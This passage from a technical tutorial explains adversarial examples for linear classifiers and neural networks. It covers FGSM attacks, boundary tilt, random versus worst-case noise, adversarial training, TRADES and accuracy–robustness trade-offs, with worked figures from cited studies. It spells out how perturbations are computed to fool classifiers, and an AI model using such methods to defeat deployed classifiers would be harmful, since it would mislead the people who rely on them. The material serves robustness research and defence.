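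Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes, on all ten digits. With the same ε, the classifier got 99.9 per cent of the images wrong. They don't report its error on unperturbed images, so the exact share of adversarial errors is unknown. The ten-digit linear classifier of Szegedy and colleagues had a test error of 7.4 per cent. If the softmax classifier had a similar error on unperturbed images, about 92.5 of the 99.9 per cent were adversarial errors.

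### How small changes add up

FGSM shifts the score by ε‖w‖1, which Goodfellow and colleagues write as the product of the number of features, the average size of a weight and ε. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average size of a weight, although each pixel contributes only a quarter of that size on average. If we add features without changing ε or the average size of a weight, the shift grows in proportion to the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough features. Others had suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks caused adversarial examples.

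Suppose every feature changes by ε, with each sign decided by a coin toss. This perturbation is as large as FGSM's in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but its effects on the score largely cancel. The shift in the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖2. FGSM's shift is therefore larger than the typical random shift by a factor of ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2, which is √d for d equal weights. The table shows the shifts for ε = 0.25 when every weight is 1.

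| Features | Shift under FGSM | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 784 | 196 | 7 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 768 | 13.9 | 55 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |

Unequal weights make the ratio smaller, and it falls to 1 if a single feature has all the weight.

Sample D in the ten-point example has a score of 1. With ε = 0.5, the four combinations of signs change its score by −3.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +3.5. Only the first change flips D, so choosing signs at random succeeds one time in four. If there are 784 equal weights and FGSM can only just flip the sample, only one of 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations works, or about one in 10²³⁶. A sample ten times closer to the boundary still flips in only about one of 400 random tries.

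For the same reason, Goodfellow and colleagues expected random noise to be a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, and they tested this on a maxout neural network. After ordinary training, its error rate on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 was 89.4 per cent. The rate was 86.2 per cent after training with ±ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4 per cent after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

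### Is the number of features enough?

Tanay and Griffin found this argument unconvincing in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They accept that the attack's shift grows with the number of features. But the score w·x grows too if the new pixels and weights resemble the old ones, so the shift does not grow relative to the score it has to overcome.

To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. They then measured the ℓ2 step length needed to make each classifier misclassify 99 per cent of the test images.

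| Image size | Features | Non-adversarial error (%) | ℓ2 length of the step | Length divided by √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.164 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 31 | 0.155 |

The larger images have 51 times as many features, but the typical change per pixel is about the same, and so is the look of the altered digits. This is a fair test of whether the number of features matters by itself. It is weaker evidence about features that bring new information, because Tanay and Griffin interpolated the extra pixels from the original ones.

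They also constructed images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in any ordinary sense. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right about equally, and it made no mistakes on new images. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, which turns the right half grey, and then a person couldn't tell which class the image belongs to either. So a linear classifier with 10,000 features is not necessarily fragile.

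### A tilted boundary

Many features are not necessary either. Take two classes with two features, where every positive sample lies at (1, 0) and every negative sample at (−1, 0). The obvious boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0, with a margin of 1 for every sample. But the rule

f(x) = x1 + 9.95x2

also classifies every sample correctly, with scores of 1 and −1. Its weights have a length of 10, so every margin is only 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. The boundary has tilted by 84° from the vertical and now passes close to both classes.

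Neither the vertical nor the tilted boundary makes any non-adversarial errors, but with ε = 0.1 the adversarial error is 0 for the vertical boundary and 100 per cent for the tilted one. The smallest successful perturbation moves a positive sample from (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.1). Nearly all of this movement is in x2, which has the same value for every sample and so carries no information about the class.

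Tilting the boundary does not reduce accuracy here because the samples do not vary in x2. The two normally distributed classes in the previous section vary equally in all directions, so the same tilt would raise their non-adversarial error from 2.3 to 42 per cent. Tanay and Griffin calculated an intermediate case with normally distributed data, in which the variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2 per cent of the predictions but shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its value at 9°.

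Tilt is the angle between a classifier's weights and the difference between the two class means, and it can become very large in trained classifiers. In a second version of the half-image problem, pure noise replaced 5 per cent of the images, and two support vector machines were trained on the result. The one allowed to misclassify some training images had a tilt of 3°, while the one required to classify them all correctly had a tilt of 87°. Both used the same 10,000 features, but only the classifier with the 87° tilt had adversarial examples that were hard to tell from the originals.

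The most extreme case again involved the 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin first whitened the images, rescaling the data so that they varied equally in every direction. Numerical errors had left a trace of variation in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. The resulting classifier was tilted by almost 90°. It misclassified only 1.5 per cent of the test images, but a perturbation about 10⁻¹⁸ long was enough to change its classification. Random noise could do this too, since even 1/28 of the length of ordinary noise is far more than 10⁻¹⁸.

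### What each account explains

The formula in the previous section for the distance from a class mean to a tilted boundary shows how the two accounts fit together. It also gives the average signed margin for any data with two equally common classes, because the constant b cancels out of the average of y·f(x):

average signed margin = ½ × distance between the class means × cos(tilt)

For the ten samples, half the distance between the class means is 0.76 and the tilt is 21.5°, which gives the average of 0.71 found earlier.

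This formula doesn't include the number of features. In the ℓ2 norm, the average margin is small if the class means are close together or if the boundary is tilted. Fawzi and colleagues stress the first cause. They prove that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no non-adversarial errors, its average margin can't exceed half the distance between the class means, however one trains it. Tilt isn't necessary for a small margin, either. Their brightness classifier for images of vertical and horizontal lines has no tilt, yet its margin is only 0.1 because the class means are only 0.2 apart.

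The change needed per feature (the ℓ∞ margin) is the straight-line distance to the boundary (the ℓ2 margin) divided by ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2, which can be as large as √d, where d is the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues are therefore right that a given straight-line distance can be spread over many features until no single change is noticeable. The same ratio explains why random signs do so little, but not why the straight-line distance is short in the first place.

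For the 3s and 7s, it is less clear how much of the fragility comes from tilt. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the perturbation had no recognisable connection with the two digits, but Tanay and Griffin think it looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, which would mean the tilt was moderate. Yet the choice of weights clearly made a difference. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* reports that, with the same number of pixels and the same ε, training a classifier with a penalty on large weights reduced the error under the same attack from 99 to 59 per cent, although the non-adversarial error rose to 4 per cent.

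### Random noise near a flat boundary

In two dimensions, random noise easily finds a nearby boundary. If we move a sample with a margin of 0.1 to a random point within 0.2 of it, it crosses a straight boundary about 20 per cent of the time. Sutton and colleagues prove a limit for any number of features d. If the sample lies at a distance r from a flat boundary and the noise comes from a ball of radius R, the probability of crossing is at most

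½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

With r = 0.1, R = 0.2 and 784 features, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Almost every random direction in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so random noise moves a sample almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues compare the two kinds of perturbation by length. For each sample, they measure how long a random perturbation must be to change the prediction 1 per cent of the time. They prove that, for a linear classifier, this length exceeds the distance to the boundary by a factor that grows like √d. With d = 784 features, the factor should be about 28 / 2.33 = 12, because a normally distributed shift exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time. For their linear classifier of handwritten 4s and 5s, the noise had to be 0.97 long on average, about 12 times the distance to the boundary and almost the length of the image itself.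 For two classifiers with curved, polynomial boundaries, the ratios were 11.3 and 10.5.

Sutton and colleagues use a model with two balls to show that a classifier can be accurate, fragile and resistant to noise all at once. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary lies halfway between the two centres. Suppose that there are 10,000 features, the samples are spread evenly through the balls and the centres are only 0.1 apart. The balls overlap almost completely. In so many dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so a typical sample is about 0.05 from the boundary, give or take 0.01. Their formulas then give these results:

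- the classifier gets fewer than two samples in a million wrong;
- an attack of length 0.1 leaves fewer than two in a million correct;
- a random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

The noise fails only because it has to cross a gap of 0.05. Sutton and colleagues also consider two half-balls whose flat faces touch. A classifier can separate these perfectly, but most samples lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and random noise moves a sample by a similar amount towards or away from it. Adding features shrinks both distances by the same factor, so the noise keeps causing errors. With very many features, noise of radius 1 changes the classification of a quarter of the samples.

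They then tested neural networks on three collections of images, training a separate network for each pair of classes. They attacked the images with a gradient method and recorded the shortest perturbation that worked. For each vulnerable image, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was several times the length of the attack perturbation. They also attacked networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise columns give the percentage of vulnerable test images that at least one random perturbation flipped. For the first three rows, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

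| Images | Features | Vulnerable to the attack (%) | Noise 2× as large (%) | 5× (%) | 10× (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |

On the CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cats, noise rarely caused an error, even when it changed at least one pixel by more than the entire brightness range. The table also overstates the effect of a single random perturbation, because one success in 2,000 tries is enough to count.

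Still, the networks are more sensitive to noise than a flat boundary would allow. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as large as the attack would change the classification of at most 0.02 per cent of images if the boundary were flat, but Sutton and colleagues found that it changed 40.6 per cent. Either the networks' boundaries bend towards the samples in some directions, or the gradient attack missed closer points on the boundaries.

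### Noise errors as a sign of adversarial errors

Random noise can also serve as a measuring instrument. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that a linear classifier's error rate on noisy copies of a sample fixes the sample's distance to the boundary. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each feature, then

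distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the previous section. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. This holds for any number of features, but the length of the noise, about σ√d, does not stay the same. It is 0.17 with three features and 5.54 with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image. An error rate of just 1 per cent on perturbations 5.54 long therefore implies an adversarial error 24 times closer.

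Ford and colleagues tested whether this holds for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave an error rate of 1 per cent, then searched for the nearest error with a repeated gradient attack. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula for a linear classifier predicts. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that these networks' adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from their errors in noise, and that one can explain them without assuming anything strange about the boundary.

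The match is looser for single images. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to one photograph of a panda made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.25. The attack found this error at 0.19. When any wrong class counted, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the shape of sets under a normal distribution, to bound how far noisy images are from an error. The bound holds for any classifier. If a classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the copies of an image made with σ = 0.1 noise, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat, and any other shape brings them closer. The result doesn't limit how far the original image is from an error.

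The findings of Ford and colleagues are compatible with those of Sutton and colleagues, though they may seem contradictory, because both follow from the same geometry. Noise rarely causes errors even when the boundary is close, so even a few errors in noise are a sign that it is very close. The absence of errors in a noise test is much weaker evidence that the boundary is far away. For a linear classifier and noise with σ = 0.1, ruling out an error within 0.5 of an image would require confirming that the error rate in noise is below 3 in 10 million, which no practical number of random tests per image could do.

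The two teams' findings differ more on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors farther away on average, though it helped more against noise than against attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce the share of images open to attack, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Both results can be true, because an image may well remain vulnerable after its distance to the boundary has grown.

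### Noise that shifts the score in one direction

Random noise that averages to zero leaves the average score unchanged if the score is linear, but can change it if the score is curved. Suppose the score is 1 − x² and a sample lies at x = 0. Changing x by +0.5 or −0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, so noise that is equally likely to add either amount lowers the average score.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found average shifts of this kind. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks and randomly changed the prompts without altering their meaning, such as by changing the layout or adding typing errors or invisible characters. For many of a model's internal features and outputs, the average over the altered prompts differed from the value for the original prompt. Such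 a shift moves the sample towards or away from the boundary even without random scatter, and it sometimes improved accuracy.

The models lost between 3 and 27 per cent of their accuracy, averaged over tasks, depending on the model and the kind of change. These averages don't show how common such losses are, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1 per cent. They found better evidence that the shift matters by estimating it for each prompt and subtracting it from the outputs. This recovered, on average, between 20 and 93 per cent of the lost accuracy, but accuracy on the original prompts fell by 1 to 16 per cent.

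Zhou and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the two-ball model, acknowledge that these losses appear to conflict with the earlier finding that noise is nearly harmless. They attribute this to the number of directions along which the data vary. The features in each task vary mainly along four or five, while the two-ball results assume very many. With five equal weights, an attack is only √5, or about 2.2, times as strong as a typical random change, so noise has a reasonable chance of pushing a sample across a nearby boundary. The small number of directions explains why random scatter does more harm here, but it doesn't explain the average shift, because zero-mean noise would not change a linear score on average however few directions there were.

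## How training places the boundary and sets the margins

A linear classifier's margins depend on its weights and its constant b, and training sets both. Many boundaries may fit the training samples about equally well. The loss and any penalty on the weights determine which one training produces.

### Maximum-margin fitting

The basic support vector machine, which maximises the smallest margin, has no solution for all ten samples. Without E and J, its solution is x1 + x2 − 2.5, the second rule from the comparison of error curves. H and I lie on the line x1 + x2 = 2, and D lies 0.71 from the segment between them. A boundary that separates D from H and I can therefore be at most half that distance, 0.35, from the nearest of the three. The rule x1 + x2 − 2.5 gives all three this margin, while 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 gives D a margin of only 0.2.

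When no boundary separates the classes, the support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), plus a penalty on the length of the weights, ‖w‖2. The hinge loss is zero only when y·f(x) is at least 1. Because y·f(x) is the ℓ2 margin multiplied by ‖w‖2, the loss penalises correctly classified samples within 1/‖w‖2 of the boundary as well as misclassified ones.

### How ℓ2 regularisation changes the angle

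ℓ2 regularisation adds λ‖w‖2² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the weights and b by the same number doesn't move the boundary, so it may seem odd that a penalty on length affects robustness at all. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain it through the loss. If m is a sample's signed ℓ2 margin, its logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−‖w‖2·m)), which has two simple limits:

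- If ‖w‖2 is very large, the loss is about −‖w‖2·m for a misclassified sample and almost zero for a correct one. Training then minimises the distance by which samples are wrong, and correct samples hardly matter.
- If ‖w‖2 is very small, the loss is about log 2 − ½‖w‖2·m for every sample. Training then maximises the average signed margin.

The hinge loss behaves the same way. A strong penalty turns the boundary toward zero tilt because the average signed margin is largest there.

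The table below shows the switch on the ten samples. Its three rules make the same ten predictions, and the third has weights parallel to the difference between the class means. The last two columns give the average logistic loss after rescaling each rule so that its weights have length 5 or 0.5.

| Rule | Tilt | Average signed margin | Average distance by which samples are wrong | Loss at ‖w‖2 = 5 | Loss at ‖w‖2 = 0.5 |
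|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 | 21.5° | 0.71 | 0.100 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| x1 + x2 − 2.5 | 13.4° | 0.74 | 0.106 | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| 1.3x1 + 0.8x2 − 2.75 | 0° | 0.76 | 0.111 | 0.670 | 0.548 |

With long weights the first rule has the lowest loss, and with short weights the third does.

Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per digit and 81 penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. The weakest penalties gave the lowest training error and the strongest gave the largest average margin, while test error was lowest in between. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted into directions in which the images vary little, eventually to fit a handful of difficult training images. How far it tilted depended on the pair, since 7s and 9s are much harder to separate than 0s and 1s.

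A very strong penalty leaves b poorly determined, because the average signed margin doesn't depend on b when the classes are equally common. If the third rule's constant were −2.975, which puts the boundary halfway between the class means, its average margin would still be 0.76, but it would also misclassify D. Tanay and Griffin attribute the very high errors of their most heavily penalised classifiers to this weak constraint on b.

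Even without a penalty, the training algorithm determines which boundary is chosen. Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier work which found that gradient descent on an unpenalised loss acts like ℓ2 regularisation whose strength fades as training continues. Other training algorithms correspond to penalties in other norms.

### Adversarial training of logistic regression

ℓ2 regularisation affects robustness indirectly. Adversarial training puts the attack into the loss, by fitting the classifier to the worst perturbation of each training sample. For a neural network, a program has to search for that perturbation at every step. For logistic regression there is a formula, because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖1. The worst-case loss is therefore

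L_adv = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖1 − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss in 2014, but the formula they printed multiplies the whole exponent, including ε‖w‖1, by y, which is correct only for y = +1. For a negative sample, the printed formula makes the attack reduce the loss. For example, H has y = −1 and a score of −2. Its loss is 0.13 without an attack and 1.70 under the worst attack with ε = 0.5, but the printed formula gives 0.004 for that attack.

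The loss becomes easier to interpret if m now stands for the signed ℓ∞ margin, so that y·f(x) = ‖w‖1·m:

L_adv = log(1 + exp(−‖w‖1·(m − ε)))

This is the ordinary logistic loss with ε subtracted from every margin. An ℓ2 attack gives the same formula with ‖w‖2 and the ℓ2 margin. A sample's loss falls towards zero as the weights grow if its margin is larger than ε. If the margin is smaller, larger weights increase the loss, and the boundary has to move to bring it towards zero.

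This also changes how boundaries rank by loss. In the two-point tilt example, the upright and tilted rules give every sample a score of 1 or −1, so both have an ordinary loss of 0.31. With ε = 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm, the worst-case loss is 0.33 for the upright rule and 0.47 for the tilted one.

Because ‖w‖1 appears in the loss, adversarial training resembles an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖1 to the ordinary loss. An ℓ1 penalty pushes ‖w‖1 down with the same force λ regardless of the samples, whereas in adversarial training each sample pushes it down with a force of ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label under attack. For the example rule and ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.98 for E, 0.43 for D, 0.09 for C and 0.0001 for A. The force is therefore weak for samples with large margins, and it nearly disappears if all samples have large margins.

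The penalty from adversarial training doesn't fade for samples the classifier can't get right. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if a model already fits its training data badly, adversarial training makes the fit worse. They still consider the ℓ1 penalty more pessimistic than adversarial training, especially with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately. In their experiments on a maxout network, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong and left the network stuck with more than 5 per cent error on its training set, while weaker penalties brought no benefit.

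Tanay and Griffin had more success with ℓ2 regularisation on a small digit-reading network. A strong penalty reduced its test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent and increased the size of the perturbations needed to change its classifications. They found that the penalty helped less as networks became more nonlinear.

### A loss with one term for each kind of error

The worst-case loss doesn't distinguish between a sample that is wrong from the start and one that an attack flips. The TRADES method of Zhang and colleagues uses a separate term for each. With φ(z) = log2(1 + exp(−z)), the loss for one sample is

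φ(y·f(x)) + max over δ of φ(f(x)·f(x + δ) / λ)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the scores before and after the attack, and is large when they have opposite signs. The second term doesn't use the label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled samples. λ balances the two terms, and a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. This λ is different from the one in the regularisation penalty.

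Because φ(0) = 1, each non-adversarial error contributes at least 1 to the first term, and each sample that an attack can move to the boundary contributes at least 1 to the second. The average loss is therefore never lower than the robust error.

For a linear classifier, the worst product f(x)·f(x + δ) is |f(x)|·(|f(x)| − ε‖w‖q). With ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm and λ = 1, D contributes 0.45 to the first term and 3.72 to the second, because it is correct but easy to flip. E contributes 4.40 and 2.45. The 2.45 penalizes E for being near the boundary, although E is already on the wrong side. The second term would be just as low with E deep in the wrong class as with E equally deep in the correct one, so only the first term pulls E toward the correct side.

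For networks with several classes, Zhang and colleagues multiply the second term by 1/λ. They trained networks with different values of 1/λ and attacked them with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, both in the ℓ∞ norm. The error rates below, in per cent, are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Multiplier 1/λ | CIFAR-10, non-adversarial | CIFAR-10, adversarial | MNIST, non-adversarial | MNIST, adversarial |
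|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest setting reduces adversarial errors by 34 percentage points but increases non-adversarial errors by 10 points. On MNIST the increase is barely noticeable, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably because the task is easier. In their alternating-interval example, the choice is between two classifiers. A very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very small one to the constant classifier.

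### The accuracy cost for two normally distributed classes

For normally distributed classes, one can calculate the best possible classifier of each kind. The accuracy cost remains even then, so imperfect training is not its only cause.

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Bayes classifier then has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies most on features that vary little compared with the distance between the classes. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights that minimise the robust error under an ℓ2 attack:

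w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖2 = ε

Here I is the identity matrix, and ε must be smaller than ‖μ‖2. These are the weights that the Bayes classifier would have if every feature contained extra noise with variance τ. The extra noise barely changes the weight of a feature that already varies a lot, but it greatly reduces the weight of one that varies little. As ε approaches ‖μ‖2, τ grows without limit and the weights become parallel to μ, the same zero-tilt direction that strong ℓ2 regularisation favours.

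For example, let the first feature have a mean of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The features vary independently and ε is 0.5, which gives τ = 0.26.

| Classifier | Weights | Tilt | Non-adversarial error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | (2, 30) | 78° | 0.02 | 71 |
| Lowest robust error | (1.59, 1.13) | 27° | 1.4 | 5.5 |
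| First feature only | (1, 0) | 9° | 2.3 | 6.7 |

The second feature is very reliable on ordinary data, but an attacker can move it from 0.3 to −0.2. The best robust classifier still uses it, but with far less weight, and makes almost ninety times as many non-adversarial errors as the Bayes classifier. A curved boundary wouldn't lower the robust error, because Kumano's formula gives the lowest robust error of any classifier, linear or not. Kumano mainly studies transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. Adversarial training can also lower their accuracy on unperturbed inputs, even with unlimited data.

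An ℓ∞ attack shifts the weights differently. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies this by fitting a linear classifier, perturbing every training sample against it, and fitting a second classifier to the perturbed samples. For a linear classifier, the perturbation moves all samples of a class by the same amount, so only the class means change.

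With two independent features of variance 1 and μ = (2, 1), the first classifier has weights (2, 1). An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 moves the positive mean to (1.5, 0.5), and these are the weights of the second classifier. The second feature's weight falls from half of the first feature's weight to a third of it. Here the second classifier has the lowest robust error of any linear classifier. But if ε is larger than one of the means, two stages aren't enough. With μ = (2, 0.3), the second classifier has weights (1.5, −0.2). An attacker can exploit the negative weight by pushing that feature the other way, and the best weight for it is zero.

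Wang and colleagues study how adversarial training affects a classifier that relies on a misleading feature, such as one that recognises water birds by the water behind them. If the misleading feature is easier to separate than the real one, training with ℓ∞ perturbations can make the classifier depend on it even more, which lowers accuracy on data where the two features are no longer correlated. The perturbations help if the real feature is easier to separate, and also in a wide range of cases where the misleading feature matches the label only moderately often. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers accuracy on unperturbed data therefore also depends on which unperturbed data one uses to measure it.

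### When accuracy and robustness agree

Kumano's two formulas give the same direction, and so the same boundary, if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying μ by Σ only changes its length. This is always true if the features are independent and have equal variances. The trade-off then disappears for every ℓ2 attack with ε below ‖μ‖2. For example, one boundary had both the lowest non-adversarial error and the lowest robust error for Shi and Ding's two normally distributed classes.

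Under an ℓ∞ attack, equal variances aren't enough to remove the trade-off. For example, if μ = (2, 1), subtracting 0.5 from both means changes their ratio, and so changes the classifier's direction. Among linear classifiers, the trade-off disappears if the variances are equal and all the features that differ between the classes differ by the same amount, because the subtraction then leaves the direction unchanged.

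There is also no conflict if inputs from different classes always lie more than 2ε apart. A rule that gives each input the label of the nearest possible sample then makes no errors of either kind, because an attacked sample is at most ε from where it started and more than ε from every sample of the other class. The alternating intervals fail this condition because differently labelled points lie right next to each other at the borders.

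A linear classifier may be unable to follow the nearest-sample rule. In the 5 × 5 images of vertical and horizontal lines, any two images from different classes are more than 2.8 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the nearest-sample rule is robust to every attack with an ℓ2 norm up to 1.4. A linear classifier that gets all the images right has an average margin of at most 0.1, which is half the distance between the class means.

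Fawzi and colleagues extend this limit to classifiers with some non-adversarial errors. If the classes are equally common and all samples lie within a distance M of the origin, then

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½ × distance between the class means + 4·M·R_nat

The bound follows from two facts. First, the average distance from the boundary equals the average signed margin plus twice the average distance by which samples fall on the wrong side. For the ten samples and the example rule, this is 0.71 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.91. Second, a misclassified sample can't be more than 2M from the boundary unless the classifier gives every input the same label. When the class means are close, a linear classifier can therefore have a large average distance only if it makes many non-adversarial errors.

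Even a few errors can make the bound too loose to explain much. Fawzi and colleagues used images of 4s and 5s, for which M is 1. The linear classifier had a training error of 4.8 per cent, which makes the second term 0.19, more than twice the measured average distance of 0.08.

More flexible classifiers can escape the limit on linear ones. For line images with 2 × 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give a classifier based on products of pairs of pixels. It makes no errors and has an average distance of 0.71 to its boundary, however small the difference in brightness between the classes. On the 4s and 5s, both measures improved with more flexible support vector machines:

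| Support vector machine | Test error (%) | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0 | 0.08 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Radial basis function, narrow | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The search used to measure distances to the curved boundaries may miss the closest point, so those distances could be somewhat too high. Accuracy and robustness still rose together here, which is possible because the linear classifier was too simple for the task.

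### How much data robust fitting needs

Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it may take many more samples than finding an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ, independent noise and d features. The means have length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1, and the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single training sample is then enough to learn a linear classifier with an error of at most 1 per cent. Keeping the robust error that low under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε takes a number of samples roughly proportional to ε²√d, except for very weak attacks, where one is still enough.

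The cause is noise in the weights. Suppose that there are 10,000 features, that every feature has a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, and that the weights are the average of y·x over n training samples. Each weight is then the correct value, 1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5/√n. The noise in different weights largely cancels out when the classifier adds up a score, but it doesn't cancel in ‖w‖1, which decides how far an attack can move the score. For ε = 0.5, the approximate results are:

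| Training samples | Average size of a weight | Non-adversarial error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.004 | over 99.9 |
| 4 | 2.15 | below 0.001 | 71 |
| 10 | 1.51 | below 0.001 | 0.4 |

The average of y·f(x) is about 1 per feature in every row. The attack lowers it by 2.03 per feature with one training sample, but by only 0.75 with ten. The non-adversarial error alone gives no reason to collect more than one sample.

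Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better on such data, whatever shape of boundary it uses. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, the expected robust error is close to 1/2 or higher.

In their second example, the number of samples needed for robustness depends on the shape of the boundary. Every feature is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One sample is again enough for an accurate linear classifier, but a robust one needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as ε²d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The classifier can instead first replace every positive or zero feature with 1 and every negative one with −1. An ℓ∞ attack with ε below 1 can't change the sign of any feature, so this step undoes the attack. The classifier learned from one sample then has a robust error of at most 1 per cent.

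MNIST images are nearly binary, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a thresholding step to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. They take this as a sign that MNIST is an unusually easy case. On CIFAR-10, which has no such shortcut, an adversarially trained network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47 per cent of attacked test images right.

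When data are scarce, the right penalty can partly make up for the shortage. Vilucchio and colleagues combined adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, each at its best strength. They used normally distributed features and labels from a linear rule. With few samples per feature and a strong attack, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error because it led to fewer adversarial errors. The rate of these errors depends on ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2, which an ℓ1 penalty keeps low by concentrating the weights on few features. Without an attack, they expected the ℓ2 penalty to do best on such data. As ε increased, the best penalty moved gradually from ℓ2 to ℓ1, and at intermediate values of ε a penalty between the two did better than either.

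## Neural networks: when margin and gradient are only estimates

A neural network's score is a curved function of its input, so no single list of weights gives the direction to the boundary. Very close to a sample x, however, a smooth score is almost linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w, and the distance to the boundary becomes an estimate:

distance ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖q

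Goodfellow and colleagues expected this approximation to be good enough for an attack because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. But the gradient gives only the slope at x, and the slope may be different at the boundary.

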